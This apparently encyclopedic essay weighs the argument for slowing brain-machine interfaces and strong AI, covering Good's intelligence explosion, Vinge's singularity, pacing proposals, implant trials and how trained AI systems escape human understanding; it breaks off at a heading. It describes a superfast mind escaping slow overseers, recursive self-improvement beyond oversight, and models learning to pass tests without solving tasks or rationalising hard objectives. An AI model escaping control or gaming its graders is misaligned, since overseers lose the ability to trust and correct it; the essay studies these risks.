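# Arguments for and against slowing brain-machine interfaces and strong AI because posthuman outcomes are unpredictable

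## The argument and where it came from

Brain-machine interfaces and strong AI are two lines of technology that might one day produce minds far more capable than any human's. A brain-machine interface, or brain-computer interface, is a device that reads from or writes to the nervous system and links it to a computer. Strong AI, which also goes by the name artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all mental tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued for decades about where these technologies might end, and some of them have concluded that people should slow the work down because nobody can say what the resulting minds would do. Their argument has four steps:

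1. Brain-machine interfaces or strong AI can produce minds far beyond ours.
2. We cannot foresee what such minds will want or do.
3. Some of the possible outcomes are terrible and irreversible.
4. So we should slow the development of these technologies.

Steps 2 and 3 are in slight tension, because if nobody can foresee what such minds will do, it is unclear how anyone knows that some outcomes would be terrible. The usual answer is that step 3 requires only that terrible outcomes be possible. A person who cannot predict next year's weather still knows that it may bring floods. But the same ignorance means that wonderful outcomes are possible too, so step 4 does not follow from possibility alone. Supporters must also hold that slowing down makes the terrible outcomes less likely, by enough to justify the losses from delay, and that somebody is able to do the slowing. Much of the dispute is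 about these claims, which supporters often leave unstated.

Critics object to different steps. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle both argued against thinking machines, and anyone they persuade can reject step 1, at least for AI. Their arguments don't apply to brain-machine interfaces, where a human brain still does the thinking. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing-list post, disputed the claim in step 2 that a world of superhuman minds is "unknowable", though he would accept "qualitatively less understandable". On step 3, the philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, warns against assuming that a world with posthumans and no humans would be worse than one with humans and no posthumans. Others accept most or all of the first three steps but reject the conclusion. The philosopher Max More, in the Extropy Institute's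 *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), took the dangers of runaway AI seriously but thought that giving up the technology was both unworkable and unethical.

Someone can also reject step 2 and still reach step 4. A person who feels sure that superhuman machines would be hostile doesn't need to argue that the outcome is unpredictable.

### What the terms cover

Superintelligence means a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field. Strong AI only has to match people at nearly everything, so the argument needs some reason to think that strong AI leads to superintelligence.

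Intelligence amplification means raising human ability with tools or implants, as opposed to building a separate artificial mind. It only partly overlaps with brain-machine interfaces. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor is a brain-machine interface, but it does not raise their abilities beyond the normal human range. A desktop computer may amplify intelligence without an implant.

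"Posthuman" has the least settled meaning of these words. Roden uses it for descendants of present humans who have ceased to be human through a history of technical alteration, and he counts artificial minds among the descendants because human technology produced them. His definition leaves open whether the change is for the better. It covers both of the technologies in step 1, so it is more useful here than the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Roden quotes. Bostrom calls a being posthuman if it has at least one central capacity greatly beyond what any current human could reach without new technology, and the capacities he considers include healthspan as well as cognition. On that definition, a person who stays healthy for three hundred years is posthuman but might want exactly what people want now. Step 2 hardly applies to such a person, because the argument is about posthumans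 with strange minds and long life alone does not make a mind strange.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The fear is older than the electronic computer. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) starts in 1863, when the satirist Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and called for "war to the death" against machines of every sort. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control. The mechanism that later writers rely on came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War.

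In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

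The most quoted version appeared in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The process is now called recursive self-improvement.

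The loop depends on each gain in intelligence producing a further gain of similar size. If the easy improvements come first, later ones may get harder faster than the designers get smarter. Roden similarly says that the technology must be "extendible", meaning that improving it yields a corresponding increase in the intelligence it produces. Human reproduction is not extendible, to use an example from the philosopher David Chalmers, because better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Software seems a fairly good candidate, and implants a worse one, if only because each new model requires surgery and time for the brain to learn to use it. Good's argument therefore gives less support to step 1 for brain-machine interfaces than for AI.

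Good wrote only briefly about what the machines would do, and he was rather open-minded about it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he expected the change to society to be "unimaginable". He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, with the condition, often dropped from quotations, that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

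None of this led Good to step 4. His 1965 paper opens by saying that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He later changed his mind, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book on AI risk. In a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in that sentence. He still did not ask anyone to slow down. He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

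### Vinge's essay

Good supplied the mechanism for step 1. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the best-known statement of the unpredictability step. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Muehlhauser's timeline includes an earlier statement from 1974 by Julius Lukasiewicz, who thought it unlikely that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device.

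Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between computers and humans might become so intimate that the users would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge saw the number of routes as a further reason to expect the event, since failure on one would not block the others. It also means that a policy aimed at a single route might only change which one succeeds first.

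Vinge based his dates on the trend in computer hardware. He knew that enthusiasts had been promising machine intelligence "in thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes that he added in 2003, which appear in the anthology reprint Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he still thought the range reasonable. He also gave what he considered the strongest argument against the whole idea, which is that engineers might get all the computing power they need and never manage to organise it. He put this half-seriously as a law that the effectiveness of software (S) grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware (H). In symbols, S = k log H, so every doubling of H adds the same amount to S. If hardware improved exponentially, software would then improve only linearly, and there would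 be no intelligence explosion.

That objection to step 1 now looks weak. Vinge feared that engineers would never learn to "teach" machines instead of programming them, but teaching is roughly how developers now build AI systems. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions one product of that approach, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

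Vinge argued that superhuman minds would be very hard to predict, mainly by comparing their arrival to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each solution has to be tested in the world. Humans can test solutions in their heads, and so can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals, and that they would not be our tools, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

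This comparison is only about speed, and speed alone does not make a mind unintelligible. Vinge saw this difficulty and distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-equivalent mind running faster. To show that even this would be hard to contain, he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the masters is more than a century for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. But the prisoner's wish to escape is easy to understand. *Strong superhumanity* is a difference in the kind of mind. Vinge's example is a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years without reaching a single human insight.

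Step 2 requires strong superhumanity. A mind that is merely faster than ours poses a problem of control, but its aims could still be familiar. The only evidence for strong superhumanity is an analogy with dogs, which may be a poor model for us because humans, unlike dogs, have language and a theory of minds in general. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. In the magazine version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he suggested minds that communicate at bandwidths far above speech and whose selves can be copied, merged, or resized to fit a problem. He thought an era of such minds would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

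Hanson pressed Vinge on this in 1998 in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which he invited 34 people to comment on the idea and 13 did. Early in the discussion Vinge reduced his position to two claims, which Hanson passed on to the mailing list: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". These are steps 1 and 2, though this version of step 2 is much weaker than the wall across the future that the essay describes. Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that superhumans will bring big changes. The weaker claim may still be enough to support slowing down, because the future doesn't have to be completely unpredictable to justify caution.

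Vinge had no doubt about step 3, that things could go terribly wrong. He said human extinction might not be the scariest possibility, because a posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human level, including some that would only process signals. He hoped at first that intelligence amplification would be safer, since people would take part in the change themselves, but he ended up unsure. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and that because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, a creature built from nothing might be more benign than an amplified human.

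He did not endorse step 4 either. He thought bans would merely ensure that someone else got there first, and that the most people could do was influence the initial conditions. In his 2003 notes, he added that even this may depend on how fast the transition to superhuman control happens. In a "hard takeoff" it takes a few hundred hours and would be very hard to plan for. In a "soft takeoff" it takes decades or more than a century, which leaves room for experiment. The two men who did most to shape the argument's premises therefore both thought that people could not carry out its conclusion.

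### What "slowing" could mean

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the most famous call to stop in *Wired* (2000). He asked for relinquishment, which he described as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted this for genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Relinquishment means giving up a line of technology altogether, with no date for resuming it.

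A pause halts development temporarily, while pacing lets it continue without a general halt, but no faster than safety work can keep up with. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a pacing proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. AI companies would adopt common limits on measured capability, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says the aim is to keep recursive self-improvement, the loop Good described in 1965, from happening without human oversight.

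Real measures can mix pausing and pacing. Landymore reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work (alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or society intend). The company will also wait fourteen days before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. Each delay is a small pause that serves a policy of pacing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) shows that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats a "speed limit" against full recursive self-improvement and pacing the frontier as separate principles for legislation.

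Differential technological development means changing the order in which technologies arrive by delaying dangerous ones or speeding up protective ones. Even Max More's reply to Joy is partly consistent with this approach, since he wanted faster work on defences and could accept voluntarily giving up particular dangerous methods where safer ones exist.

People on both sides switch between these policies, but an argument about one may not apply to another. More's practical objection was that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large benefits. This is a serious problem for worldwide relinquishment, but it does not apply to a company that delays its own training run by six weeks. Different premises about superhuman minds also support different policies. If humans cannot understand such minds even in principle, a pause for study would achieve nothing, so someone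 who believes this should favor relinquishment or give up on slowing. If people can learn to understand them given time, a pause or pacing makes sense and permanent abandonment goes too far.

The newest version of the argument shows that its exact form affects which technologies it would slow. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes *relative to people*, and Altman would let those limits rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow. Such a limit restrains AI but gives no reason to restrain brain-machine interfaces. If an interface could make people more capable, the limit would be a reason to build one sooner.

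## How far brain-machine interfaces could change a mind

Step 1 holds for brain-machine interfaces only if an implant can make its user think better than any human, or in some quite different way, rather than just restore lost abilities. Step 2 holds only if the user's aims become hard to foresee. These are separate changes. Most of the evidence about ability comes from implants that read the brain, while most of the evidence about aims comes from implants that stimulate it.

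### From neurons to a cursor, and back

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2016. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads lined with electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes detect spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal to one another. A neuron in the motor cortex may fire faster when a person tries to move a hand left and slower when they try to move it right, and the pattern across about a hundred electrodes is enough to steer a cursor.

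A program called a decoder turns these patterns into commands. To train it, engineers ask the user to attempt known movements while the implant records, then fit a model that links each pattern of spikes to the attempted movement. Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* describes a system in which two participants attempted 30 finger movements, each standing for a key on a virtual keyboard. Speech decoders work in much the same way, but the user tries to move the mouth and throat. The software identifies speech sounds, assembles them into words, and plays them aloud, sometimes in a copy of the user's old voice.

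These devices mostly read attempts to move, not thoughts in general. In an account of their work together, trial participant Casey Harrell and researcher Card describe the signals as intentions that never reach the muscles. Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. His implant lets him act on those intentions without relying on his muscles, but it adds nothing to the thinking that produces them.

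Sending information into the brain is harder than reading it out. An electrode can make neurons fire by passing a small current into the brain, but it affects whichever neurons are nearby, and a meaningful sensation may depend on particular neurons firing in a particular order. The most encouraging results come from animals. Kennedy (2014), in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the "moment of singularity"*, describes experiments in which monkeys received artificial sensations through electrodes in the cortex. The monkeys could not interpret the signals at first, but they later began to make sense of them and then learned new discrimination tasks faster. Kennedy calls this a new sense. If that is right, an adult brain can learn to use input that evolution did not prepare it for, as a transformative interface would require.

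Results in people are mixed. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) cites a trial in which artificial touch improved a participant's control of a robotic arm. But *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work on implants that stimulate the retina to restore sight, every patient who had one was still legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business.

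### Human trials in late 2026

Santhosh reported for Reuters that Neuralink had 12 implanted users in September 2025 and 21 trial participants by January 2026. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that by November the company counted more than 30 and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, for people with ALS. A pivotal trial is the study a company relies on when it applies to sell a device, and the FDA has not approved the implant itself.

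Neuralink's best typing speed is 40 words a minute, using imagined finger movements, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays the company's own update. Neuralink wants to reach 140, about the speed of conversation, by decoding speech. Its speech trial, VOICE, began in October 2025 and should finish in October 2028, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*. Particle News' *Neuralink shows brain implant turning thought into spoken words for ALS patient* reports that an early demonstration had a delay of a few seconds and made errors.

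In the best-known complication, some of the threads pulled back from Arbaugh's brain, and his control of the cursor got worse for a time. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* says the threads then stabilised and his performance recovered. For the second patient, the surgical team reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface, and no threads retracted. In January 2026 the company reported no serious adverse events related to the device. Outsiders can't check this very well because Neuralink has still not published the peer-reviewed paper it promised on its human results, as the critical newsletter The Drey Dossier complained in December.

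The fullest record of daily use comes from one man, Harrell, who takes part in a trial run by the University of California, Davis. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he used his speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months. The system has a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Harrell rated 79% of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct, and he was able to correct 13%. The typing system with 30 finger movements had two users. The faster one typed 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

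Neuralink's competitors are at an earlier stage. Paradromics, a Texas company, announced in September 2026 that the first participant with its Connexus implant had spoken with her grandchildren by phone, in words she chose herself. In October the FDA allowed the company to recruit across the United States for what is still an early feasibility study. Its evidence that the implant lasts comes from two sheep, in which it reports more than four years of stable recording. Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman, launched in January 2026 as a research lab that hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

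These trials enrol people with severe paralysis and try to restore abilities they have lost. They give only indirect evidence about enhancement, because they were not designed to test what an implant could do for a healthy person.

### Counting bits

Engineers compare interfaces by the number of bits they carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a device that lets its user pick from a menu, the usual measure is the Wolpaw formula, which gives the bits in each selection:

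B = log2 N + P log2 P + (1−P) log2[(1−P)/(N−1)]

Here N is the number of choices and P is the probability that the device picks the one the user intended. The first term is the information in a perfect selection. When the device makes mistakes, the other two terms are negative and subtract the information lost.

Suppose a device offers the 26 letters of the alphabet and gets 90% of selections right. The first term is 4.70 bits. The second subtracts 0.14 and the third subtracts 0.80, which leaves about 3.8 bits per selection. Getting one letter in ten wrong therefore removes about a fifth of the information. The rate is the bits per selection divided by the time each selection takes, so a letter every two seconds gives 1.9 bits a second. In *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces*, users had ten targets and needed four seconds for each choice, which gives at most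 0.83 bits a second, even with perfect accuracy.

According to *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test*, the formula assumes that the user is equally likely to want any of the choices, that the device is equally accurate for all of them, and that every wrong choice is equally likely. None of these assumptions holds for real keyboards. The formula also doesn't account for how people correct mistakes, as *World's fastest brain-computer interface* notes. With 26 letters and 50% accuracy, it gives about 1.4 bits per selection, but a user who has to delete each wrong letter, with a delete command that also fails half the time, would on average make no progress.

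A bigger problem for comparisons is that English is predictable. Zheng and Meister use the classic estimate that each character of English text carries only about one bit, because readers can guess much of what comes next. The faster user of the typing implant produced 110 characters a minute, which is 1.8 bits a second at one bit per character, but about 9 bits a second if one treats all 30 keys as equally likely and ignores errors. Companies can therefore correctly report very different bit rates for similar devices.

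Neuralink's best figure is more than 10 bits a second for moving a cursor, according to Tesla North, compared with 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse. The task is to click targets in a grid, where each target is about equally likely, so this rate isn't comparable with rates for English text. But it does suggest that an implant can match a healthy hand at a simple task, and perhaps slightly beat it.

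Paradromics' *Platform* claims a much higher figure, more than 200 bits a second, which the company got by playing tones to sheep and decoding them from the animals' brain activity. This measures how much the electrodes can pick up when the brain receives a fast signal from outside. It doesn't show that a sheep or a person can express information that fast.

### Whether a wider channel makes a greater mind

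In 1993 Vinge thought direct links to the brain were feasible at low bit rates, and that even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients who otherwise had to use menus. He thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. This was a cautious estimate, as Zheng and Meister put the nerve's capacity at up to 100 million bits a second, based on about a million fibres that can each fire around 50 times a second and carry about two bits per spike.

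The optic nerve carries input, though, and a person's output could be much smaller. Zheng and Meister argue that people's actions convey only about 10 bits of information a second, whatever they are doing. They count how many different actions a person could choose among in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at one bit per character gives 10 bits a second.

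Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate perceiving from moving, to check whether slow fingers explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so taking in a whole arrangement means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, and took slightly longer to solve it. If hands were the bottleneck, solving should have taken much longer than studying. Memory champions do not get far above this rate either, even though they only have to look and remember.

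The table lists these rates alongside those of some implants. The implant figures are all based on one bit per character and five characters per word.

| Activity or device | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes attempted handwriting | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing implant, faster of two users | 1.8 | Scientific American |
| Neuralink typing at 40 words a minute | 3.3 | Tesla North |
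| Memorising binary digits, world record | 4.9 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech implant at 62 words a minute | 5.2 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Memorising a deck of cards, 2018 record | 17.7 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 | Zheng and Meister |
| Link that would help stroke patients | 100 | Vinge |
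| Connection to the optic nerve | 1,000,000 | Vinge |

Musk's case for Neuralink, as Zheng and Meister quote it, is that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that a faster link would let them live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". People could do any of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they were doing all of them at once, but they actually do one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

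*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) notes that the exact figure is open to dispute, and some rates in Zheng and Meister's own list are several times higher. The New York Times (2024) reported an objection from the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who thinks the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, though he accepts it for conscious tasks. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and would benefit from a higher limit, also accepts that there is a bottleneck, and in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he puts it at less than 50 bits a second. If he is right, a perfect implant might make a fast typist about five times faster, which would be very useful but would not create a new kind of mind.

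Jiang points out a gap in the argument. All of these rates come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that no muscle has ever expressed. Jiang calls this an open empirical question but doubts that the stream is thousands of times faster. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, but their rhythms run at similar speeds, possibly because brains evolved to control muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals.

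Even if an implant could read such a stream, it would not be clear which parts the user meant to say. Jiang distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the states software can decode, and what a person is willing to confirm. A word may become active in the brain because someone is about to say it, has just read it, or is trying *not* to say it. More electrodes help the software find the word, but the user still has to decide whether to say it, and deciding takes time.

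If an implant removed every delay between a decision and its effect, the user would still make decisions at the same pace and with the same concepts. This would fall short even of Vinge's weak superhumanity, because the mind would run no faster.

Faster input would not obviously help more. Jiang argues that physical skills, at least, can't be downloaded like files, despite the popular hope that people will one day download skills. A pianist's skill depends on that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, and on corrections learned over years. Copying the pianist's brain activity into someone with different hands would not give them the skill, although stimulation might help them learn it faster. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain, the possibility that matters most for thinking.

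Kennedy is more hopeful. He imagines people with total memory and unlimited powers of calculation who, as Musk also hopes, would stay a step ahead of intelligent machines. But he also asks how a brain could absorb so much information without being overwhelmed. He thinks the most likely answer is that the knowledge would stay in outside computers, which people might search much as they search Google. In that case, having an implant seems similar to having a very good phone.

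A more powerful version would connect the user to an AI system that does most of the thinking. Ten bits a second is enough to approve even a very complicated plan. Together, the human and the AI might achieve things that no human could, and other people might find their decisions baffling. But the implant only saves some typing, and the AI would be just as hard to understand if the human used a keyboard.

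Vinge thought that creating a very different mind would take more than connecting a brain to a computer. He wrote that adding to the paths already in the brain would be "vastly more intractable" than using them, and that a grid of receivers "certainly won't do it". He suggested putting the grid in place while the brain was still forming, starting with animal embryos, so that the brain might grow up using it. Neuralink now holds a patent on a related idea for brains that have already formed. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the surface of the cortex. The neurons would grow into the brain, and the device would read them with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. This would avoid pushing threads through tissue and could in principle give the brain new circuits,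 though a patent doesn't show that the method works.

### Whether an implant could change what a person wants

How much an interface can change a mind depends little on its bandwidth. Surgeons place deep brain stimulators in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and, less often, obsessive-compulsive disorder. A stimulator has a handful of electrodes and sends out a repetitive pulse that carries almost no information, yet it has reportedly changed people's moods, impulses and tastes.

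One of the clearest examples of a brain implant apparently changing a person's tastes comes from *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014). It describes a man who received a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much for Johnny Cash, but after the treatment he developed a strong preference for Cash's music. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, though the evidence comes from only one man.

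Larger studies suggest more mixed effects. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, followed 29 patients from before their operation until 18 to 24 months after it. Their movement improved a great deal, but their social lives did not. There were conflicts in 17 of 24 couples, only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working returned to their jobs, and some patients said they no longer felt like themselves. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this the electrical stimulation caused. The patients had also changed their medication, and drugs for Parkinson's disease can themselves cause impulsive behaviour. Someone who suddenly no longer needs a carer may also want their marriage to change for ordinary reasons.

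In *Neuropsychological and psychiatric changes after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Witt and colleagues (2008) compared 60 patients randomly assigned to stimulation with 63 assigned to the best medical treatment. After six months, the stimulated patients did worse on some tests, such as producing words quickly, but were less anxious, and the researchers found no general decline in thinking or mood. These tests would have caught a large loss of ability, but probably not a new taste in music or a new set of priorities.

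Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argue that philosophers have made far too much of the evidence that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. For *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, they searched more than 1,500 articles on stimulation and changes in personality, identity or agency. More and more theoretical papers mentioned these changes, but very few studies had looked for them in patients. The review shows that nobody has measured the changes well and that many confident statements about them trace back to a few cases, but it doesn't prove that they are rare.

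A device can also change how people see themselves without stimulating the brain. In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that learned to predict their seizures and warned them in advance. Some felt more confident and in control, while others were distressed by the constant advice. One woman came to feel that the device was part of her and grieved when she had to have it removed. Six interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are. The software influenced these people only through what it told them, which a phone could also do.

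Implants that both read and stimulate the brain raise a harder problem. Doctors already use devices that detect the start of a seizure and respond with a pulse, and others that adjust stimulation for Parkinson's disease in response to brain activity. Few people object to a device that controls a tremor, but if a similar device kept someone's motivation or contentment near a target, whoever set the target would be choosing part of what that person wants. The user might well approve afterwards, but it would be hard to know how much that approval should count, because the device would have helped produce it.

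This is a good reason for caution about stimulation, but it gives little support to step 2. The reported effects are kinds of change people already understand, such as becoming more impulsive, less anxious or fonder of country music. Patients' families may be upset, but they can still say what they want. It is hard to predict which patients will change and how, but this is ordinary medical uncertainty that better trials could reduce.

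### From an implant to a posthuman

No implant today comes close to making anyone posthuman in Roden's sense. Neuralink's device has about a thousand electrodes, while the brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons. The device reads from a small part of the motor cortex, and the user's own brain still handles reasoning, memory and judgement.

More electrodes would help produce a mind unlike a human one, but two other requirements may be harder to meet. The brain would have to think with the added hardware as it does with its own tissue. Kennedy's monkeys learned to interpret a new signal, but they did not gain a new way of reasoning, and nobody knows how an adult brain would acquire one. The hardware would also have to be capable of thoughts that a human brain can't have on its own. Such hardware would already be close to strong AI, and engineers who could build it might have little need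 to attach it to a person.

A gradual route is harder to rule out. A person might receive many upgrades over decades, each small and easy to understand, and end up with a mind their younger self would not recognise. Present trials cannot show whether that would happen, because they last a few years and the devices do not build on one another in this way. But each upgrade would need surgery, so the change would probably be slow enough for other people to watch it happen.

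## How AI systems outrun human understanding

A brain implant builds on a human brain, which people have long experience with. Strong AI has no such starting point. Its developers create it through training, and they can only partly explain how the resulting system works, even though they can copy it exactly.

### Why nobody wrote the program

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At first the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, its error, or loss, is −log2 p. A model that gave the right word a 25% chance has a loss of 2 bits, and one that gave it a 50% chance has a loss of 1. The training program then works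 out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the loss with respect to θ)

Here θ is one parameter and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over trillions of words. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader scores the attempts, and similar small steps make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

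People write the training rule, choose the text and design the grader, but nobody writes the machinery that turns a question into an answer. Training favours whatever scores well, and very different machinery can earn the same score. Suppose a grader rewards a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. A model that solves the underlying problem will get the same reward as one that has only learned to satisfy the tests. Developers can tell them apart only on a task where the two strategies produce different results, and the model may not be given such a task until after its release.

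A system can be predictable even if no one knows how it works. People predict one another fairly well without neuroscience, and developers can predict a lot about a chatbot by watching it. Step 2 of the argument for slowing down is that we cannot foresee what greater minds will want or do. That doesn't follow from our ignorance of how AI systems work unless observation also becomes a worse guide as systems become more capable.

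### Pachocki's warning

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI systems already outrun human understanding. In *An Alien Mind*, he describes AI as "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, he writes, much as neuroscientists find them in a brain, but nobody has a full description of what the whole system does. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and the results get harder to interpret as the systems improve. Current methods also improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, so test scores give a skewed picture of what a model can do.

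Pachocki divides alignment into two problems. Goal alignment means getting an AI to try to do what someone has asked. Value alignment means getting it to hold to broad principles and apply them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or in situations unlike any in training. He worries most about value alignment, because more capable systems work with more abstract ideas and in less familiar settings. A model may apply a principle well in every case its trainers thought of and still apply it badly in others.

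Developers have two main ways to teach values, and he finds weaknesses in both. They can reward good conduct during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but it depends on the training covering enough kinds of situations. Or they can build on what the model learned from human writing, by adding texts that show good conduct or by steering the model towards a well-behaved character it can already imitate. But if developers then train the model to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, using good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective.

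The word "alien" in the essay's title is open to challenge. Pachocki uses it because machine intelligence comes from a very different process than human intelligence, but that doesn't guarantee its goals will be strange. Language models learn human concepts from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes them less foreign to us than we are to Vinge's dogs. Nobody has a theory of how much of that likeness will survive as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training, and Pachocki doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

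His essay contains few numbers, and he bases some of his expectations on internal results that readers can't inspect. OpenAI also gains if investors believe that its systems are extraordinarily powerful. But the essay also contains statements that are awkward for an AI company to publish about its own products. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns.

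### Reading a model's reasoning

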